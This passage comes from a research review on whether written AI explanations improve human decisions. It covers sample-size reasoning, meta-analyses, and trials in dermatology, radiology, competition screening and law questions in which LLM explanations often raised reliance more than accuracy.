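independent decisions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Decisions by the same doctor aren't independent, because some doctors are better at the task or trust the model more. If each person makes $m$ decisions and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95. The hospital then needs $3{,}700 \times 1.95 / 20$, or about 360 people per arm. Four arms would need more than 1,400 people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports an average of around 350 people without special expertise per experiment of this kind.

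Marusich and colleagues had 80 people in each explanation condition, who made 20 decisions each. On the same assumptions, their 1,600 decisions per condition are worth about 820 independent ones, and the smallest effect that they had an 80% chance of detecting is

$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.21}{820}} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 points. They found no significant effect on accuracy, but this doesn't show that there was none. If a trial of that size measured a gain of 1 point, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5.

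Anyone who wants to claim that an explanation has no effect should decide in advance which effects would be too small to matter. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which reports experiments that use language models in place of people. They treat changes in accuracy of up to roughly 5 points as practically zero, and conclude that there is no effect only if at least 95% of the estimated probability falls in that range. When they compared a full display that included a written explanation with a basic display of the prediction and input data, only 34.8% of the probability fell in that range. The difference was far from significant, but the data could not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

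Many researchers plan for a "medium" effect instead. On this basis, Alufaisan and colleagues planned for 50 people per condition, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned for about 53. In a two-arm trial, a medium effect conventionally means a difference of half a standard deviation in people's scores. With 20 decisions per person and the assumptions above, that is about 7 percentage points of accuracy, more than many explanations could plausibly add. Even so, stating a target effect is better than usual practice. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, found that 88.1% of 126 quantitative studies reported no power calculation.

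Treating each person's decisions as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Buçinca and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the rise from 68% to 74%, but the details of their test suggest that it treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as separate observations. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.05, the p-value would be closer to 0.1. They repeated the experiment with almost the same setup and got the same main results, which is more reassuring than the original p-value. Guo and colleagues advise fitting a statistical model that accounts for differences between individuals and the order of the cases.

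The number of cases also matters, because if every doctor judges the same 20 moles, recruiting more doctors adds little evidence about how the explanation would work on other moles.

### Proxy tasks and ratings

Asking people what the model will decide, or whether they like an explanation, is much easier than studying real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether these easier methods lead to the same conclusions as those studies. They compared two types of explanation for the food photographs. One showed four similar plates for which the AI had fat-content data, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

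In the first experiment, 183 people saw an explanation and the plate's true fat content, and predicted what the AI would decide. This is a *proxy task* because it stands in for the decision people would really face. Their predictions were right 64% of the time with both types of explanation. Most preferred the similar plates (62%) and trusted them more (58%).

In the second experiment, different people judged the fat content with the AI's help. This time 63% preferred the lists of ingredients and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time if the explanation showed similar plates and 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. A designer relying on the proxy task would have seen no difference in performance between the two explanations. Choosing by people's preferences in the real task would have favored the explanation that left more of the AI's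 errors uncorrected.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can ignore it. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as people doing the proxy task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, so the hospital should ask participants to think aloud only in a pilot study, not in the trial.

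Proxy tasks are still a good way to measure simulatability, but they can't replace the trial when the question is whether doctors make better decisions.

### Case selection and feedback

Researchers often choose cases to set the model's accuracy in the trial. Cohen and colleagues picked ten difficult puzzles for each arm, six of which the model had solved, so that participants would have enough errors to catch. But the specialised network solved 87.9% of ordinary test puzzles, so participants saw its mistakes far more often than they normally would.

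This can reverse a result. In the invented mole trial, the explanation raised $A$ from 80% to 90% and lowered $E$ from 60% to 37%. If people behaved the same way whatever the model's accuracy, the formula for accuracy would give these results:

| Share of cases where the model is right | Prediction only | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 63% | −7 points |
| 70% | 74% | 74% | 0 |
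| 90% | 78% | 85% | +7 points |

The hospital can therefore include extra errors to measure $E$ more precisely, and then recalculate accuracy with the model's real value of $q$. The correction is approximate, because people who see more mistakes may become more sceptical.

The mix of outcomes can matter in the same way. In an earlier trial with the same fraud analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), half of the purchases were fraudulent. Explanations seemed to recover much of the accuracy that the analysts lost when they saw the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague and counted the cost of errors. They found no benefit from explanations. They changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change led to the different result.

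Giving participants feedback can also affect the result. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, which gradually teaches them how good the model is, as the heatmaps seemed to do in the hotel-review trial. Every arm received this feedback, so it doesn't favour any one of them, but it may leave less for an explanation to add. A doctor who waits weeks for a laboratory result, or never learns what happened to a mole she left alone, gets much less feedback. The trial should give participants as much feedback as they would get at work.

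### Order, users and unplanned analyses

People get better with practice and also get tired, so researchers should randomise the order of conditions when each person takes part in several. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, so each worked through all the conditions in the same order: the purchase data alone, then the model's score, then the explanations, with the random and irrelevant ones last. They noticed that the analysts seemed to get better at ignoring explanations as the trial went on. Researchers should also randomise where the model's errors appear. Buçinca and colleagues put them at the same six positions for everybody, so all participants met their first error at the fourth question.

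Those three analysts at least do the job being studied. Cohen and colleagues recruited science and engineering students, and most participants in *Explanation Navigator*, which concerned credit limits, knew little about AI or about applying for a credit limit. Such samples are fine for early tests, but Peters and Carman found that 68.2% of 220 papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. The hospital may have to choose between 30 of its own doctors and 1,400 strangers. A trial with 30 doctors can detect only a large effect, while a precise result from strangers may not apply to doctors. Several hospitals could pool their doctors, or each doctor could judge more cases, although each extra case adds less than the last when one doctor's decisions are correlated.

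Finally, the hospital should publish its main measure, sample size and planned analysis before it collects data. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a software framework for trials of explanations, includes a checklist whose first question about study design is whether researchers have done this. If an explanation has no effect and researchers test five independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. Marusich and colleagues registered three hypotheses, about accuracy, reliance and confidence. They labelled their later findings, including signs that explanations made people less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones, as exploratory, so those findings still need to be tested in a new trial.

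### Revealing the explanation in stages

Researchers can show the same person the prediction first and the explanation afterwards, instead of comparing separate groups. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered each visual puzzle on their own, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction, then to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

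This design needs far fewer decisions, because each person serves as her own comparison. Suppose the explanation leads doctors to correct 6% of their answers and spoil 3%, a net gain of 3 points. Only the 9% of answers that change carry information about the effect, and the number of decisions needed is about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.09}{0.03^2} \approx 780$$

before any allowance for correlation, compared with 7,400 in two separate arms.

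One problem with the staged design is that doctors must commit to an answer before seeing the prediction, which they don't normally do. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which people decided more accurately when they had to commit first, so this step can itself change the result. People may also stick to an answer they have already given. Because the explanation always comes last, a change in a doctor's answer after it could come from having more time to think. The hospital could check this by giving some doctors an explanation with no content, or just a second look, at the final stage.

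Staged trials are most useful as pilot studies, where they can show which answers change and in which direction. For the final decision, separate arms are better, with the prediction and explanation shown together if doctors will see them that way at work.

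## Trials in which explanations raised agreement more than accuracy

The hospital calculated that a trial needs about 360 people per arm to reliably detect a gain of 3 percentage points. Few trials of explanations are that large, but a meta-analysis can pool many small ones. In the pooled trials, the average gain in accuracy from adding an explanation to the model's prediction was close to zero. Three recent trials of written explanations suggest part of the reason. In all three, the explanations made at least some people follow the model more often without clearly improving accuracy.

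### Pooled results

Schemmer and colleagues published the first meta-analysis in 2022, which covered only nine articles. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026; XAI means explainable AI) reports that they found people did better with predictions and explanations than with no help, but that adding explanations to predictions made no significant difference. Later papers cite the meta-analysis as a positive or negative result, depending on which comparison they mean.

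*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments to compare people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, and including an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference.

Haag's own meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, all of them about classification tasks with right and wrong answers. It measures each effect as a standardised difference:

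$$g \approx \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of people's accuracy}}$$

It then averages the effects, giving each a weight of $1/(v_i + \tau^2)$, where $v_i$ is the uncertainty due to the study's size and $\tau^2$ is an estimate of how much the true effects vary between studies. Large studies therefore count for more, but their advantage shrinks when the true effects vary widely.

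| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction with explanation, against prediction only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The assumptions behind the hospital's calculation imply that people's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 points. An effect of 0.52 then corresponds to roughly 7 points, and an effect of 0.09 to a little over 1. A single trial would need about 1,900 people per arm to detect the smaller effect reliably. Five unusual results accounted for most of the disagreement between studies, and the pooled effect hardly changed (to 0.10) when Haag left them out.

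Even that small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated every study for risk of bias by checking, for example, whether researchers had assigned people to arms properly, dropped participants afterwards or reported results selectively. The gain over prediction alone was 0.05 in the 17 low-risk studies, 0.11 in the 12 that raised some concerns and 0.28 in the four high-risk ones, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

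Four studies is a small sample. For the middle group, the paper also reports an interval that includes zero and a p-value of 0.02, which are inconsistent. In the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies reported larger gains (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be chance. The safest reading is that the better-run studies give no good evidence of a gain over prediction alone, and that any average gain is probably small.

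The type of explanation doesn't seem to make much difference. Feature attributions scored 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02. Counterfactuals describe a small change to the input that would alter the output. Haag found no significant difference between the three types. He excluded 82 articles because they had no suitable control group, so much of the research on explanations can't help answer this question.

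The meta-analysis pools results on accuracy but not on reliance, so it can't show whether people followed the model more. It also covers only those three types of explanation, so it gives little evidence about the prose explanations that general-purpose models write.

### Neutral and persuasive narratives

Marusich and colleagues tested narrative explanations written by GPT-4o on 320 people recruited online. Half of the participants judged whether a person in census data earned more than a certain income, and half whether a pupil had passed a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, and the other three also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prompts told GPT-4o to state its prediction before explaining it. Its accuracy was between 67% and 76%, depending on the dataset and the prompt.

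Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four arms (p = 0.44), but reliance on the AI did (p = 0.03). The neutral narratives raised reliance most clearly, and the mildly persuasive ones came close to a significant increase over the prediction-only condition. Reliance dropped back somewhat with the extreme narratives, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The researchers had instead expected more persuasive text to make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately.

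As in the invented mole trial, extra agreement with wrong predictions can cancel the benefit of extra agreement with right ones. Accuracy can also improve only slightly. If the model is right 70% of the time, and people follow both its right and wrong predictions 6 points more often, accuracy rises by $4.2 - 1.8 = 2.4$ points, which is probably too small a gain to detect in a trial of this size.

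In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues compared how often people followed right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the gap was widest in the group that saw only the prediction. With narratives, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This suggests that the narratives made people less discerning, but the flat accuracy result doesn't confirm it, because a harmless rise in reliance could also have left accuracy unchanged.

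Two other results weakly support the same conclusion. Of the 80 people in each arm, 24 were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 25 were more accurate when they also saw a neutral narrative. In the two persuasive arms, 18 and 19 people were more accurate than the AI, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who saw the extremely persuasive text also took much longer to decide after it had finished appearing. None of the narratives noticeably changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

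### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written explanations against other kinds on lay people and doctors. Nature Medicine published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. The figures here come from the preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures from the journal article.

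In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier made a prediction for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right about exactly ten of them for every participant. People judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's help and once without. The help consisted of the prediction and a confidence score, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images that had the predicted label, or a paragraph of reasons.

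GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, wrote the paragraphs. It was explaining a separate classifier's prediction, so it was in effect justifying an answer it hadn't produced. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.

With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each kind of support, in percentage points.

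| Support | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

With each step down the table, people gained more from right predictions and lost more from wrong ones, which is consistent with greater deference. Written reasons raised overall accuracy the most, by 2.9 points more than the prediction alone, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. The extra harm from written reasons when the classifier was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

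The overall gain depends on the classifier being right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, the written reasons added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other classifiers, the reasons would raise accuracy only when

$$4.8\,q > 6.5\,(1 - q)$$

which means when $q$ is above about 58%. Someone who uses a general-purpose model for a new task often doesn't know which side of that line it is on.

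Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. AI help mostly improved people's accuracy on harmless moles, where it rose by 11.1 points. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, the overall gain implies an improvement of only about 1 point on those. Under the earlier weighting, in which one missed melanoma is as bad as ten needless operations, the overall gain is mostly a reduction in the less serious error.

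One case shows how the explanations misled people. The classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely invented features and more often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. A lay reader can't tell how much such a feature should count. When the classifier was wrong, people who read its predictions with the explanations also became worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

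### Were vague explanations more convincing?

In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. That would fit the loan example, in which a vague reply implies nothing that anyone could check. However, the closest test in the preprint is narrower than this claim.

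Three dermatologists scored every heatmap, set of similar images and paragraph from 1 to 5 for correctness and informativeness. Xu and colleagues classed an explanation as low-quality if its average score was below 3 on either scale. When the classifier was right, low-quality paragraphs improved people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than low-quality heatmaps did and by 9.2 points more than low-quality sets of similar images did.

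This shows that when the prediction was right, people benefited more from a poor paragraph than from a poor heatmap. It doesn't compare vague paragraphs with precise ones, because a paragraph can also get a low score for being wrong about the photograph. The dermatologists agreed with one another moderately at best, so some explanations probably ended up in the wrong group.

The study also describes some participants as "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only when the AI was right. These participants had been less accurate than the others before seeing the AI's suggestions (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the difference in accuracy partly follows from how the group was defined. Each participant saw only two wrong predictions, so someone who is bad at judging moles may get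 both photographs wrong, and be labelled deferential, even while ignoring the AI.

### What happened with the doctors

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and using it raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average.

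The prediction and confidence score alone raised it by 25.8 points, and the version with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points wasn't statistically significant. In the preprint, its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better, with a p-value of 0.268. DHInsights reports that the difference wasn't significant, while Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and doesn't mention significance.

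The experiment had about 38 physicians for each kind of support, too few to show whether written reasons hurt doctors, help them slightly or make no difference, but its results make a large benefit over the prediction alone unlikely. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes a trial in which explanations helped specialists, raising the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with plain AI support to 82.7%.

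Xu and colleagues also conclude that the physicians resisted wrong predictions, because their accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation came with the prediction. A simpler possibility is that the physicians had few correct answers to lose. The lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong predictions could lower their accuracy a lot. If the physicians on their own were right in 11.5% of the cases that the AI got wrong, their accuracy on those cases could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would be deferring completely, but her accuracy on that case would stay at zero.

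To distinguish resistance from this floor effect, the researchers would need to count how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis. They gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, which makes it less likely that the task's difficulty explains everything. But part of the evidence for this greater reliance is the share of participants labeled "deferential", and people who know less about skin disease will more often get that label by being wrong on their own.

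The written reasons may also have helped physicians judge when their diagnoses were likely to be right. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without any AI (p = 0.018). A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a specialist, so better calibration could improve decisions even if her diagnoses don't change. However, because the comparison is with no AI at all, some of the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction and confidence score rather than the written reasons.

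### Screening ideas for a health competition

The third trial took place during the screening of entries to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that looks for promising social ventures. *The Future of Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community decided whether 48 of the entries should pass or fail. One group worked without AI, another saw only GPT-4's recommendations, and the third saw the recommendations with written rationales.

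The paper's conclusions about the rationales became less favourable in successive versions. The 2024 version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reported that screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry, and more likely to follow recommendations that came with rationales, especially on subjective criteria. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues), analysed 3,002 decisions and found that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, particularly when it recommended rejection.

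In the 2025 abstract, participants in both AI arms made better decisions than those in the arm without AI. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions beyond what the bare recommendations achieved. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a less favourable result in the latest version, from 2026. Bare recommendations still beat human-only screening, but recommendations with rationales no longer do. In that version, the rationales may have cancelled the benefit of the recommendations.

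Judging the value of the explanation requires a direct comparison between the two AI arms. The 2025 abstract reports no improvement in that comparison, and the 2026 result, as *Innovating with Generative AI* describes it, concerns only the comparisons with human-only screening. The 2026 result therefore doesn't by itself prove that recommendations without explanations are better than those with them. Suppose recommendations without explanations beat human-only screening by 5 points and those with explanations beat it by 3, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the first gain would be statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

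It is also unclear how well anyone could measure the quality of the ideas, because nobody yet knows which early-stage ideas will succeed, or will ever find out for most of those that screeners reject. A blog post by the technology consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, describes the benchmark as the judgement of four experts. If so, the trial measures how closely screeners agreed with those experts, and rejecting an unusual idea that the experts undervalued would count as correct. This matters because Lane and colleagues found signs that rationales led screeners to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. They call this evidence concerning, but a set of 48 entries can't contain many such ideas.

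The trial's strength is that it resembles ordinary work more closely than an online experiment with old census records does. The screeners judged real competition entries, and a third of the screeners were experts.

### Fluent text and the impression of competence

One proposed reason for the extra agreement is that people take fluent writing as a sign that the answer is right. This is often reasonable when a person explains a diagnosis, because a clear explanation usually takes knowledge. But a language model can write equally clear reasons for right and wrong answers. The arguments in Bansal and colleagues' law questions also had the same tone whether the answer was right or wrong.

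The dermatology study fits the idea that fluency persuades people, because lay people deferred most to paragraphs and gained more from poor paragraphs than from poor heatmaps. But paragraphs also name the features that supposedly matter and explain what they imply, while readers of a heatmap have to work out both themselves. The study didn't test fluent paragraphs without relevant content, so it can't show whether fluency or content persuaded people.

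Marusich and colleagues varied the style of the text but kept its length and reading level roughly the same. The clearest increase in reliance came from neutral text, which counts against persuasive style as the main cause, since reliance should then have been highest in the extreme arm. However, all three styles were fluent and had content. Participants got feedback after every decision, so they probably weren't using the narratives only as a substitute for information about the model's accuracy.

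In the MIT Solve trial, screeners agreed most with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues infer that people use coherence as a shortcut. But GPT-4 may write its most coherent rationales about plainly weak entries, which screeners would have rejected anyway. One could check this by looking at how often screeners in the human-only arm rejected the same entries. Randomly assigning coherent and less coherent rationales to each entry would be a stronger test.

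### Saving effort

Another explanation is that people follow written reasons because checking a case themselves is hard work. Lane and colleagues' 2025 working paper links the screeners' extra reliance to the high mental load of the task. This is plausible for people reading one application after another, but all three arms did the same kind of work, so the trial didn't test whether workload matters. A further trial could vary the workload, for instance by giving some screeners half as many entries, and check whether the rationales affect them less.

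Xu and colleagues offer a similar account for lay people, in which heatmaps take effort to interpret and similar images take effort to compare, whereas a paragraph gives people a ready-made interpretation. Their results don't quite fit this account, because people deferred more when shown similar images than when shown only a prediction, even though similar images should take more work.

The decision times that Marusich and colleagues recorded don't support the idea that people use explanations to avoid thinking, either. If they did, they should decide quickly after reading one, but those who saw extremely persuasive text were much slower. They may have been weighing the argument, or trying to work out why it was so forceful. The clock started only after the text had finished appearing, so the times don't show whether the narratives reduced or increased effort overall.

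### Anchoring on what comes first

People who see an answer before forming their own may stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Only the dermatology study varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Half of them judged each photograph before seeing it. The other half saw the suggestion first, then reconsidered their decision after the suggestion had disappeared from the screen.

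When the AI came first, the share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, but the differences were not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who received written reasons. The 153 physicians were split between four kinds of support and two orders, with about 19 in each group, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. By the second round, average accuracy was almost the same in both orders for both lay people and physicians.

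Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but their data only weakly support this. Anchoring on the AI's answer can't by itself explain why people deferred more to a prediction with written reasons than to a bare one, because both groups saw the same answer at the same point. Anchoring would have to be stronger when reasons come with the answer, and the physicians' results suggest this but don't establish it.

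The reasons could instead influence what people notice. Xu and colleagues suggest that once a paragraph mentions an irregular border, a lay person may see one in an ambiguous mole. This would explain why written reasons add to the effect of the prediction, and why people become confident in wrong answers. Diagnoses and confidence ratings can't show whether this happened. Researchers could test it by asking people to rate the border before and after reading the paragraph, and by including some paragraphs that support the same diagnosis without mentioning the border.

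## Trials in which explanations helped, and whether the gain carries over to new uses

Written explanations raised accuracy in a few recent trials, including one that tested doctors in their own specialty. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 patients each, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of picking one from a list.

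Twenty-four of the radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted either to diagnose the patient, to list and explain five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
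| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Step-by-step reasons beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2 (p = 0.04), and beat the list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). The plain diagnosis sometimes included brief reasons and averaged 63 words, while the step-by-step version averaged 189. The 7.2 points are therefore the gain from long reasons over short ones or none.

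The three prompts also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the step-by-step prompt and in 15 with the plain prompt. Radiologists followed right diagnoses roughly 90% of the time and wrong ones up to about 30% of the time, so they can't have been right on much more than 70% of the cases where GPT-4 was wrong. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with a right one would therefore raise their accuracy by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points ($(0.9 - 0.7)/20$ to $0.9/20$), even if none of them read GPT-4's reasons.

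Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the step-by-step group still did better than the plain one (p = 0.016). They also compared the groups only on cases where all three versions of the advice were entirely right or entirely wrong. Accuracy was 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 95.8% with the list, and the step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. Those percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases. GPT-4 was probably right on most of them, given how well people scored, so this is a weak test of what happens when it is wrong.

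### Did the radiologists catch more errors?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise and correct the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of the plain ones. The difference between those two groups came from other cases, including those where GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis but made a mistake in explaining it. Radiologists followed 94.0% of these diagnoses in the step-by-step group and 81.2% in the plain group.

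The doctors followed correct diagnoses with flawed explanations 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than they followed diagnoses with sound step-by-step explanations (90.8%), which suggests that they weren't checking the argument. They may simply have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the flaw in the explanation. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so even uncritical agreement would have improved their scores.

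The list made errors harder to catch. Radiologists went along with a wrong first entry 80.0% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, and 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors see five named possibilities as a complete set and stop thinking of others. They base this on older research in which people judging diagrams of possible faults tended to overlook missing ones. The list was also at a disadvantage because its first entry was right less often than the single diagnosis in the other two groups.

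### A large gain on law questions, none on puzzles

The largest gain came from a test that readers could answer from the text alone. Cohen and colleagues gave each of 80 science and engineering students ten reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, and the researchers chose questions so that it was right on six and wrong on four. Each arm had 20 students.

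| What people saw | Accuracy | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and the model's probability for each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and an expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw the model's explanation followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than ChatGPT-5, which scored 60%. Although the groups were small, the 24-point gain is too large to dismiss. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, as in the hospital's calculation, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 13 to 35 points.

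The evidence on error recovery is weaker. It comes from four questions, on which people corrected 38 of 80 wrong predictions with the explanation and 22 of 80 without it. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

Bansal and colleagues had found no significant gain from written arguments on the same kind of question. Cohen and colleagues reused those arguments as their expert-written explanations, and people scored only 7 points higher with them than with the prediction alone. ChatGPT-5's text may have helped more because the prompt asked for a sentence or two on each of the four answers, describing its content and how it related to the argument. If readers saw all of this, they had help with the answers ChatGPT-5 had rejected, including the right one when ChatGPT-5 was wrong.

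The text may also have helped people understand the questions. Cohen and colleagues recruited students through university mailing lists and paid them in Israeli shekels, so many were probably reading a difficult English test in a second language. The researchers required sufficient English but didn't test it. A plain restatement of every answer would help such readers much more than it would help a lawyer who is a native English speaker.

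The same team got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people see a grid of shapes with one panel missing and infer the rule for filling it. Among 100 students, again with 20 per arm, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four arms with AI support, which did not differ significantly from one another. People who read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations followed 84.2% of its right predictions but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones, the lowest correction rate of the four arms.

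In the staged version of the experiment, explanations raised only confidence, and only slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. When people had first disagreed with the AI, their accuracy stayed at 33.7% if the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% if it was right.

The puzzle and law experiments differed in many ways. The explanations came from different models, and Claude sometimes had trouble counting the shapes in the puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to some of its prompts. In a revised version of the paper, whose title now ends in *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, Cohen and colleagues claim that the best form of support depends on the task setting, but they concede that their experiments can't isolate which difference was responsible.

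### Can readers check the argument?

According to the leading account, some explanations work because the reader can check the argument against material in view, which is close to Fok and Weld's position on verifiability. This fits the law questions well, because the passage contains everything a reader needs. Someone told that an answer "goes beyond what the author claims" can check that against the passage. People also rejected more wrong predictions, as we would expect if checking is the mechanism.

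The other trials fit this pattern less well. Radiologists had the description and scans in front of them and were more accurate with step-by-step reasons, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. The puzzle solvers could see every panel and still missed most of the model's errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations are hard to use on puzzles because the reader has to turn words back into shapes. If that is right, readers need to be able to compare the explanation with the material easily, not just see the material.

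In a harder test, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking price in each of 16 used-car listings was reasonable or too high. All of them had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. They saw the photographs, specifications and price, along with a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings as judged by three car experts. Half the participants also read the model's reasons, which referred to the same photographs and specifications.

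Explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points across the arms. The gain was significant in the one-sided test that the researchers had registered (p = 0.025), but not clearly so in a two-sided test. People followed the model's correct verdicts 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. Although they could inspect everything the model mentioned, they overrode its wrong verdicts 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

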